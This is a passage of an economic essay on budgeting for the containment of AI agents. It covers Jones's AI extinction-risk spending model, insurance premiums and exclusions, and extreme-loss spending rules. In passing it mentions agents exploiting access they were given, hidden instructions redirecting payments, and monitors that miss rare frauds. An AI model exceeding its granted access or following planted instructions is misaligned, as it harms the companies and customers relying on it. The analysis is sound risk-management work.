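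Direct regulation doesn't depend on the company's assets. In the model in the Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, clients can't see how much a firm spends on protecting them, and firms spend too little. A minimum level of spending solves this, as does a law that shifts losses from clients to firms, but the regulator needs to know the right minimum. Gordon and colleagues add that standards can take years to write while threats change within weeks, and that a company with a fixed budget may move money from a useful measure to a required one and end up less secure. The executives they surveyed preferred grants, cost sharing and tax incentives. Those would raise spending without a mandate, but the executives' own companies would benefit from them.

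Remedies that rely on payment after the event don't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, even if the company has ample assets, because there would be no court and no one to compensate.

### Jones's estimate for society

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses the value governments place on saving lives to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year, assuming the spending removes the whole risk. The calculation excludes the value of future generations. Jones also points out that the United States gave up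 nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

In the model, people choose the share of income *s* to spend on reducing the risk. At the best share,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180 years' consumption, the product of the three is 1.8 percent. Jones first wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal" but changed this to "could be optimal" in a revision two months later.

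For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk falls along an exponential curve toward a level that no amount of money can reduce:

risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives. The effectiveness of spending is ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, *T* is ten years, and the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

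Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 percent for δ₀ and 0 to 100 percent for φ.

| | Baseline ranges | Some weight on future generations | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs where at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs where zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

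Zero is best when even the first dollar does too little, as in the Gordon-Loeb model. Jones gives the approximate condition

ξ × T × W < 1

where *W* is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline case *W* is 0.6 and the product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. It falls to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 percent. A zero therefore doesn't have to mean that AI is safe. It can also come from a run in which the danger is large and nobody knows how to reduce it.

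### A mismatch in the cost calculation

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value for *W*. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost.

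If the cost also covers ten years, the condition for zero spending no longer depends on *T*. In the baseline case, the first dollar then saves about 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. Across Jones's ranges of values, zero would be best in roughly 85 percent of runs instead of 33 percent. The published averages are therefore a poor guide to how much to spend. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, still reports a minimum of 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

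The argument from the value of life still holds after this correction, but only if spending is more effective than Jones assumes. If the first 1 percent of one year's GDP removed a tenth of the removable risk, the corrected model would recommend spending about 1.7 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Whether spending can reduce risk this cheaply is an empirical question, and Jones chose the range for ξ without data on what safety spending has achieved.

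### Other objections to the estimate

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) argues that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm, because people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. On Jones's curve, by contrast, more money never increases the risk.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. This is true of containment. Anthropic's six-week delay was a safety measure whose main drawback was slower progress, and a model with a separate safety budget cannot represent it. Lashkari also questions the surveys of AI researchers used to estimate the probabilities, because the framing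 of the questions may influence the answers.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but asks whether people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Using asteroid defense as a test case, she estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion and cut the ten-year risk to its population by 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. Such low spending doesn't show that governments are right to spend so little, and Chevalier herself suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

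Her point about free-riding is a more serious problem for any plan based on the estimate. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay. If one country slows its AI development, another may speed up. In the interview with Gilson, Jones says AI developers face the same problem, because each expects the race to continue whatever it does and may think itself safer than its rivals.

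### From a national total to one company's budget

A company could not set its containment budget from the national figure, even if that figure were correct. The figure covers everything that reduces the risk, including alignment research, defenses against biological weapons and international agreements, and the model does not divide it among companies. One percent of US GDP is more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A retailer with a refund agent adds almost nothing to the risk of extinction, so its containment budget should include very little for that risk.

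Jones suggests a tax on the chips that train AI models, with the revenue going to safety research. This would raise money from the companies that use the most computing power, but it would not reward a company for containing its agents well, because two developers with the same chips would pay the same tax.

A company could instead ask how much each of its own measures reduces the risk. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. That protects an expected $10 million of its shareholders' investment. At $10 million per life, the same reduction is worth $34 billion to the 340 million people in the United States, or 3,400 times as much. By that standard, a containment measure that costs $1 billion is worth buying if it lowers the probability of extinction by 3 in 10 million, a change too small for any existing test of an AI agent to detect.

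## What insurance prices reveal about the budget

A company that cannot estimate its own worst losses could ask an insurer for a price. Insurers have good reason to estimate carefully, because they lose money on claims if they guess too low and lose customers if they guess too high. The company can compare the premium with its own estimate of the losses its agent might cause, and a discount for a containment measure suggests what that measure is worth. Both uses are limited to the losses the policy covers.

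### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects to pay, its expenses (such as commissions, inspections and claims handling), and a charge for capital. Capital is the money an insurer holds so that it can still pay claims in a very bad year. Regulators typically require at least enough to cover a loss expected once in 200 years, according to Trout and colleagues, and the investors who provide the money want a return on it.

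Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the payment company. Each has spent $1 million on containment and has a 10 percent chance each year of a fraud that costs $20 million on average. If capital costs the insurer 10 percent a year and expenses take a quarter of the premium, then

premium = (expected claims + 10% of capital)/(1 − 0.25)

If every fraud costs exactly $20 million and the frauds are independent, the insurer expects to pay $2 billion a year. In the worst year out of 200 it pays about $2.5 billion, so it needs $500 million of capital, or $500,000 per policy. The table compares this with two other cases with the same expected claims.

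| | Expected claims per policy | Capital per policy | Yearly charge for capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fraud costs $20m | $2.0m | $0.5m | $0.05m | $2.7m |
| Frauds have a tail index of 1.25 | $2.0m | $11m | $1.1m | $4.1m |
| Every fraud costs $20m, but a tenth of the risk is a flaw all 1,000 companies share | $2.0m | $18m | $1.8m | $5.1m |

With the heavy tail, a single fraud of more than $11 billion occurs one year in 200, and the insurer has to hold money to cover it. With the shared flaw, no fraud costs more than $20 million, but there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 1,000 companies will claim at once. The premium nearly doubles, even though no company's own risk has changed.

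The numbers in such a calculation are hard to find for AI agents. Trout and colleagues propose multiplying the severity of incidents, their probability and the amount of use, then adjusting for the system's design, the industry and the chance of many claims at once. Tests of how often an agent fails in normal work would substitute for missing claims records, and deliberate attacks on it would indicate how bad a failure could be. Nuclear insurers have priced risk with similarly little data. They once estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put the rate at one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

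### What a discount says about a measure

In the simplest case above, the insurer charges about $1.37 for each dollar of expected claims. A monitor that cuts the payment company's chance of a fraud from 20 to 10 percent would lower its premium from about $5.5 million to $2.7 million. The company would save more than the $2 million reduction in expected losses because it would also pay less toward the insurer's expenses and capital.

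An insured company that received such discounts in full would therefore spend more than the risk-neutral rule recommends. On the usual curve its best budget is √(4 × 1.37) − 1, or $1.34 million instead of $1 million. With the heavy tail, where the premium is about $2.07 per dollar of expected claims, it is $1.9 million. The capital charge gives even a company that cares only about averages a reason to pay for avoiding extreme losses. (This assumes a policy without a limit, which no insurer offers.)

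A company can also use a quoted discount to estimate what a control is worth. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25 percent off for strong security, such as multi-factor login and reliable backups, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. A 25 percent discount on a $2.7 million premium is about $680,000 a year. A control that earned that discount and cost $500,000 would pay for itself before the company counted any uninsured losses.

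The size of a discount is only rough evidence of what a control does. Companies with good backups are probably well run in other ways, so the discount may reflect the kind of customer more than the backups. Premiums also change with competition. Insurers tend to relax their requirements when they are competing for business, and prices then jump after losses rise, as happened in cyber insurance during the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021. A company that took that jump as a sudden change in its own risk would have overreacted.

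The most important insurance discount for agents may be the one for limiting their authority. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that autonomy should be a primary factor in pricing because it affects both the frequency and size of claims. The same model is a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a much greater one inside a payment system. An insurer that priced this way would charge the payment company for each permission the company gave the agent, which few companies do internally.

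### Cover for AI agents in 2026

Most insurers do not yet price agents separately. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026 was "silent coverage," meaning it came from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The premium for such a policy includes no charge for the agent, so if the payment company raised its agent's transfer limit tenfold, it would pay the same premium until renewal, and perhaps afterwards.

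Silent cover is also uncertain, because most cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorized access, and an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Reuters describes an agent that a company lets into its network to fix weaknesses, but that then exploits one and exposes data. No outsider broke in, so the insurer and the company could easily disagree about whether the policy applies. The payment agent raises the same problem, since it can send money to a thief without a stolen password.

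Some insurers are responding with exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues write that several insurers have filed their own exclusions and that regulators have approved more than 80 percent of these forms. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were also spreading through policies for professional mistakes, and that most clients had not checked their cover. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty," as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

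Since agents from leading developers attacked outside companies, cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, Reuters found. QBE, for example, says its cyber policies still pay if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, and in September Beazley added a "clarifying endorsement" on AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). But some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions for two of the losses a company with agents has most reason to worry about: losses that a single model causes at many organizations, and losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision.

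Dedicated policies exist, though they are small. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products that explicitly cover some AI losses. Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own safety standard. In November Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026).

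The existence of a policy is weak evidence of where losses occur. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, in which fraud using faked voices or video was the most frequent recent danger. Three insurance products cover such fraud, while seven cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from the training data, even though the study recorded no incidents of drift. Their count of products relies on what insurers advertise, and the contracts may cover less.

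### A few model providers, and a risk that changes quickly

The shared flaw in the premium table is an example of accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses at many companies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80 percent of the foundation models that businesses deploy, so a flaw at one of them could have this effect. They also consider other possible causes, including a court ruling that widens liability for everyone, an attack that works on every model, and failures that arise only when many agents interact.

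The danger is limited because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, many developers keep a second provider ready, and weaknesses found so far have been patched quickly. Trout and colleagues judge the risk low or manageable today but expect that to change soon as companies depend more on agents.

Insurers exclude such losses because of the capital needed to cover them. If the insurer in the example refuses to pay for the shared flaw, its expected claims fall by only $200,000 per policy, but it no longer needs the $18 million of capital, and the premium drops from $5.1 million to about $2.5 million. A company that could survive a $20 million loss would gladly accept the exclusion. A company that couldn't survive it would have trouble finding a policy without the exclusion, since Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across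 many policyholders.

An exclusion of this kind is also hard to apply. To decide whether the provider's model or the company's own setup caused a bad payment, an investigator may have to rerun the instructions on the model alone and search the agent's logs. If the company kept no logs, the two sides are left to dispute the cause.

Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set premiums, and agents change so quickly that even ordinary claims are hard to price with data that old. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test systems repeatedly, perhaps every quarter, and to charge according to use.

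They argue that, with such changes, insurers could offer a single large company billions of dollars in cover by 2030, at least twenty times the largest limit above. They say this depends on insurers pooling incident data, agreeing on wording and supporting common safety standards, and concede that competition discourages all three. The authors have an interest in the outcome. Three of them, including the lead, work for AIUC, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, although their authorship did not commit their employers to the claims.

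Cyber insurance is the obvious test of that optimism, and its record is not very encouraging. After about three decades, it covers between 1 and 10 percent of all cyber losses, according to estimates cited by Trout and colleagues. Even insured companies recover only 28 percent of their losses in the average breach. The evidence that insurers can influence security is better. Losses at insured German businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, while losses across the whole economy rose by 250 percent, though careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance.

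### Where the price signal stops

An insurer charges only for losses it might have to pay. Suppose the payment company buys a policy with a $50 million limit, and frauds again have a tail index of 1.25 and an average cost of $20 million. Only about one fraud in 24 exceeds the limit, but the amounts above it make up 43 percent of the expected loss, so the insurer pays an average of $11.5 million per fraud.

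A company that treated the insurer's expected claims as its whole expected loss would set its budget too low. With a 20 percent chance of a fraud, it would budget about $520,000 (√2.3 − 1, in millions of dollars), when the best budget is $1 million. Discounts would also mislead it about what to buy, as the next table shows for discounts that follow expected claims exactly.

| Measure | Cut in the whole expected loss | Discount |
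|---|---|---|
| Monitor that halves all frauds | 50% | 50% |
| Monitor that halves most frauds but misses the worst 1 percent | 30% | 48% |
| Hard cap of $50 million on any fraud | 43% | 0% |

The insurer never pays more than $50 million for a disaster, so it would hardly care that the second monitor misses them. It also has no reason to lower the premium for the hard cap, which would remove all losses above that limit but none that the insurer covers. An exclusion has the same effect from the first dollar of loss. If the policy excludes failures of the provider's model, a company gets no discount for keeping a tested replacement from another provider.

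The limit can be unclear because policies often treat related losses as one event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers in New York was one event or two. If the same hidden instruction empties the payment company's account on three different days, the insurer may owe $50 million for one event or up to $150 million for three. The amount depends on the policy's definition of an event, which was written for losses such as burglaries and fires.

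The missing price signal matters most for judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay the damages they could owe, because neither the premium nor their own finances give them a reason to prevent the worst frauds.

### Proposals for catastrophic losses

Trout and colleagues judge that private insurers could, with difficulty, cover AI catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond about $50 billion, they expect almost no private cover. They discuss several arrangements for these larger losses, each of which would also change who has a reason to contain agents.

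One option is a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Developers of the most capable models would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a financial reason to inspect the others. Nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a body for peer inspections, backed by a mutual that gave discounts for good results, and serious incidents declined sharply. But there are many nuclear operators, and they rarely race one another to build a new kind of reactor. If five AI developers shared a $50 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion. Inspections would also require them to open their systems to direct competitors.

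Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors, who receive high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The bonds' price would indicate how likely investors think the disaster is. If a bond paid 3 percentage points more than a safe one and investors stood to lose everything in a disaster, they would presumably put the disaster's yearly probability below 3 percent, since they also want payment for bearing the risk. But outsiders know far less than developers about the danger. The trigger is also hard to define, and Leung and colleagues point out that a provider's outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match what policyholders lose. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

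Only governments could cover the largest losses. Under the American Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, as Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up flights and building projects, and they resumed it only with a federal backstop.

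The main objection is that a company worries less about a disaster when someone else will pay for it. Leung and colleagues rate this danger higher for a government backstop than for any of the five other structures they compare. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect. They reply that governments are already exposed because no government can credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. A formal backstop at least lets the government charge a premium and demand security measures in return.

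The strength of the objection depends on how much of a loss the company would have paid without help. Suppose the government covers the part of any fraud loss above $50 million for free. The best containment budget for a payment company with $5 billion in assets would fall from $860,000 to $520,000, because the company would no longer bear those losses. A company with $50 million in assets would spend $520,000 either way, since it could never have paid more than $50 million. A free backstop therefore weakens containment most at rich companies, which include the leading developers.

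If the government instead charged each company the expected cost of the losses above $50 million, both would spend $1 million, the best budget for everyone together. For a company with a 10 percent chance of a fraud, the charge would be about $850,000 a year. The charge would have to fall as containment improved. To set it, the government would need the tail index, which private insurers cannot estimate either.

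## Spending rules designed for rare extreme losses

The risk-neutral budget of $1 million leaves the payment company with about a one-in-560 chance each year of a fraud above $100 million. Several other rules give extreme losses more weight, but each needs at least one number that loss data can't supply.

Every rule is applied to the same company figures. If the company spends *z* million dollars, its yearly chance of a fraud is 0.2/(1 + *z*). Each fraud again costs at least $4 million, and the losses have a tail index of 1.25. The calculations ignore the small chance of two frauds in one year.

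### Value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a company has only a small stated chance, such as 1 percent, of exceeding. Wang, Chaudhury and Rao (2008) applied it to security spending in *A Value-at-Risk Approach to Information Security Investment*. They collected daily activity data from a large financial institution, drew on interviews with its security managers to simulate its daily losses, and estimated the value at risk using extreme value analysis. A manager can then choose an investment that suits their attitude to risk instead of minimizing only the expected cost. Because the losses were simulated, the study illustrates a method but is weak evidence of how large real losses are.

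For the payment company, the 1 percent value at risk, *V*, is the amount that satisfies

0.2/(1 + z) × (4/V)^1.25 = 0.01

which gives

V = 4 × [20/(1 + z)]^0.8

It is about $44 million with no extra spending, $25 million with a budget of $1 million and $14 million with a budget of $3 million. A company that wanted to keep it below $20 million would have to spend $1.67 million.

Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst cases are, a criticism that Perrier also mentions. Suppose the payment company could cap the loss from any fraud at $100 million. The cap would remove 36 percent of the expected loss, but the value at risk would stay at $25 million because no loss near that amount would change. A security manager whose target was to lower value at risk would have no reason to pay for the cap.

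Value at risk can also hide a possible loss when a company reviews its agents separately. If an agent has a 0.9 percent chance of losing $50 million, its 1 percent value at risk is zero. Two such agents, failing independently, have a 1.8 percent chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $50 million.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst *x*% of cases, for a chosen *x*. For a Pareto tail, it equals the value at risk times *a*/(*a* − 1), where *a* is the tail index. With an index of 1.25, expected shortfall is five times the value at risk, or $126 million for the payment company at a budget of $1 million. The $100 million cap would lower it to $55 million, so a manager who targets expected shortfall would want the cap. The two agents have an expected shortfall of $45 million each and about $50 million together, so reviewing them separately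 would no longer miss the risk.

To turn the measure into a budget, the company can treat the expected shortfall as capital it has to set aside and charge itself for holding it. With a charge of 5 percent a year, it minimizes

z + 4/(1 + z) + 0.05 × 220/(1 + z)^0.8

The first two terms are the familiar spending and expected loss. The third is the charge, since the expected shortfall is about $220 million with no extra spending. The best budget is where

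4/(1 + z)² + 8.8/(1 + z)^1.8 = 1

which is about $2.9 million. The same 5 percent charge on value at risk gives only $1.5 million.

A company that holds such a reserve can base the rate on its cost of capital, much as an insurer does. A company without a reserve can base the rate only on how much it dislikes very bad years. A rate of 2 percent gives a budget of $1.9 million, and 10 percent gives $4.3 million.

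Expected shortfall is also much harder to estimate than value at risk, because it averages over the losses for which there is least data. Value at risk looks more reliable largely because it ignores how far losses exceed its threshold. With no extra spending, changing the tail index from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the payment company's value at risk from $29 million to $61 million and its expected shortfall from $88 million to $670 million. At an index of 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite and the rule based on it gives no budget.

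### A ceiling on the probability of a disaster

A limit on value at risk caps the probability of a large loss. If the payment company keeps its 1 percent value at risk below $20 million, its chance of losing more than $20 million is below 1 percent. Safety regulators usually write the rule as a probability, and for much rarer events. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

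Suppose the payment company decides that losses above $100 million may happen no more than once in 1,000 years. The rule is

0.2/(1 + z) × (4/100)^1.25 ≤ 1/1,000

The left-hand side is 0.00358/(1 + *z*), so the company has to spend at least $2.6 million.

In *An Extreme Value Approach to Information Technology Security Investment* (2005), Wang, Chaudhury and Rao applied similar reasoning to attacks that overload a website. A system fails when the level of attack exceeds its level of protection. They used a regional bank's traffic data to estimate how high traffic could rise, so that the bank could buy enough capacity to keep the chance of failure below a chosen threshold. They treated the level of protection as equal to the level of investment. This assumption suits server capacity better than AI agents, since nobody knows how much spending would make an agent resistant to a given hidden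 instruction.

A ceiling works even when the average loss is infinite. With a tail index of 0.9, the payment company would need to spend about $10 million, whereas the risk-neutral rule gives no answer. The company only has to estimate how often losses exceed $100 million, not by how much.

That is also a weakness, because a loss of $101 million counts the same as a loss of $10 billion. Some regulators deal with this by making the limit stricter for larger accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times less likely. If the payment company used the same ratio, it could allow losses above $1 billion only once in 100,000 years, which would take a budget of $19 million, and losses above $10 billion only once in 10 million years, which would take $112 million. At an index of 1.25, frauds ten times as large are only about 18 times less likely,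 so no budget on this curve meets the limit for every size of loss, and the company would need a hard cap.

The rule also doesn't account for the cost of safety. A ceiling of one in 10,000 years would raise the budget from $2.6 million to $34.8 million. A ceiling of one in 100 years would require nothing, since the company already meets it. Other industries offer little guidance on which ceiling to choose. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere. Yet the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

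A company also has to decide what the ceiling covers. If it runs ten payment agents and allows each a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, its total chance is about one in 100. The US rocket launch regulator once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

The hardest problem is checking whether a company has met its ceiling. Being 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 agent-years without a loss above $100 million. Until then, everyone has to rely on estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. If the payment company claimed a tail index of 1.5, for example, its required budget would fall to $600,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors,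 or splitting the estimate so that each assessor sees only one step on the way to the harm.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, since tests of capability are more reliable than estimates of risk.

Ceilings also work better alongside fixed guarantees. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that today's AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees. But a company can sometimes get a guarantee from something other than the model. For example, if the payment company's bank refuses any transfer that would take the year's total above $20 million, the limit holds however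 the agent behaves, as long as the agent can't change the bank's instructions.

### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable." In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that this means employers must take a safety measure unless the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law in most workplaces, compares a measure's ratio of costs to benefits with a "disproportion factor." If the ratio is higher than the factor, the employer can refuse the measure.

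The law protects people's health and safety, so applying it to a fraud is only an analogy. With a disproportion factor *D*, the payment company has to keep spending until one more dollar saves only 1/*D* of a dollar:

D × 4/(1 + z)² = 1, so z = 2√D − 1

When *D* is 1, the budget is the risk-neutral $1 million. It rises to $2.5 million when *D* is 3 and to $5.3 million when *D* is 10.

As a precedent for these factors, in 1987 HSE told the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that it would use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. But HSE has no formula for deciding when costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. The general principle is that a greater risk justifies a higher factor.

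The test also corrects two weaknesses in a company's own incentives. It counts harm to the public, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether a company can afford a measure. A payment company with only $5 million in assets, which would otherwise spend nothing, would have to spend the same $2.5 million as a rich competitor.

The result depends on how the company groups its measures. The $2.5 million figure comes from testing each extra dollar separately. If the company instead had to accept or refuse one large package, a factor of 3 would require it to accept any package on the same curve costing up to $11 million, because an $11 million package would avoid $3.67 million of expected losses, a third of its cost. Most of that benefit comes from the first few million dollars, and the last few million add almost nothing. A regulator who wants to avoid requiring that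 extra spending has to assess the measures separately.

Uncertain estimates raise the requirement further. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the employer has used a cautious value, a cost-to-benefit ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty is not convincing evidence against a measure. If the payment company has to use a cautious tail index of 1.1, a factor of 3 gives a budget of $4.1 million.

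Multiplying the expected loss may still justify little spending on preventing a very rare disaster. The checklist works through an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a probability of one in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. If that figure is multiplied by 10, the company might have to spend about £93,000. A tail index of 1 or below causes the opposite problem, because the expected loss is then infinite and multiplying it by three sets no limit on spending.

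HSE therefore does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only basis for a decision, and an employer can't use one to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice. Many safety regimes combine the test with a ceiling. A risk above the ceiling is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and a company has to keep reducing a risk below it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. If the payment company had to meet both the one-in-1,000 ceiling and the test with a factor of 3, it would have to spend $2.6 million, the amount needed to meet the ceiling. With a factor of 10, the test would require more than that.

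Britain's gross disproportion test is being challenged in the nuclear industry, which has applied it most carefully. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended requiring only what is proportionate. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces the idea to a 2011 judgment that called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry and complained that excessive caution had led to costly upgrades with no health benefit. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that by the end of September only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and some clarifications, including risk definitions, were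 more than 90 days late.

American regulators are moving in a similar direction. For 50 years, companies that use radioactive materials have had to stay below fixed dose limits and keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable." *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to keep the limits and drop the open-ended duty. The health physicist Emily Caffrey calls the duty a fair idea in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), but says it forced companies into ever stricter measures and left "reasonable" ambiguous. A company that adopted a disproportion test for its agents without fixing the factor could expect the same arguments every year.

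### Planning for the worst plausible tail

The rules so far take one loss distribution as given. A company can instead admit that it has several candidates and choose the budget that does best under the worst of them. Decision theorists call this a maxmin rule, because it maximizes the minimum result. If the payment company considers every tail index from 1.1 to 1.5 plausible, it minimizes

z + (largest expected loss in the range)/(1 + z)

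The worst case is always the lowest index, 1.1, so the rule gives the best budget for that index, about $2.0 million.

The company doesn't need probabilities for the different indices, but it does need to know the lower end of their range, because the budget depends entirely on it. If the range went down to 1.05, the budget would be $3.1 million. If it went down to 1.01, the budget would be $8 million, and if it went down to 1, the rule would give no finite budget. Ranges estimated from real cyber losses often include 1, so a company that followed the data strictly would need some other limit on its losses before it could use the rule.

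Planning for the worst case also wastes money if that case is wrong, about $700,000 a year if the true index is 1.5. Minimax regret, a milder rule, minimizes the most the company could lose by not knowing the index. For the same range, it sets spending at about $1.26 million, which leaves the company at most about $220,000 a year worse off than if it had known the index. A manager who expects criticism for overspending as well as for losses might prefer this rule, but it too depends on the ends of the range.

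*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a broader method, Robust Decision Making, which planners use widely for climate and disaster risks. An analyst tests each option in many plausible futures and against several measures of success, then looks for one that does acceptably in most of those futures. Suppose the payment company can spend $1 million or $3 million on a monitor, or cap each fraud at $20 million at a cost of $2 million a year in lost usefulness. The table shows each option's yearly cost plus the expected loss that remains.

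| Tail index | $1m monitor | $3m monitor | $20m cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.2m | $3.6m | $3.7m |
| 1.25 | $3.0m | $4.0m | $3.9m |
| 1.1 | $5.4m | $5.2m | $4.0m |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | $4.2m |

The smaller monitor is the cheapest option if the index is 1.25 or 1.5. But the cost of the cap hardly changes from row to row, and a company that can't tell which row applies may reasonably pay extra for that stability. The comparison can only include futures that someone has thought of. If thieves could get around the cap by stealing customer records, for example, the last column would be wrong in every row. Ziosi and colleagues say the method remains largely untested for the most capable AI systems.

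### Waiting before a step that cannot be undone

The rules above all address how much to spend now. When a purchase is expensive and irreversible, waiting for better information may be worthwhile. Economists call the opportunity to decide later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the duty to buy something. Lawrence Gordon and co-authors analyzed security spending this way, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), and found that the value of deferring an investment rises with uncertainty and that companies that share information have less reason to wait.

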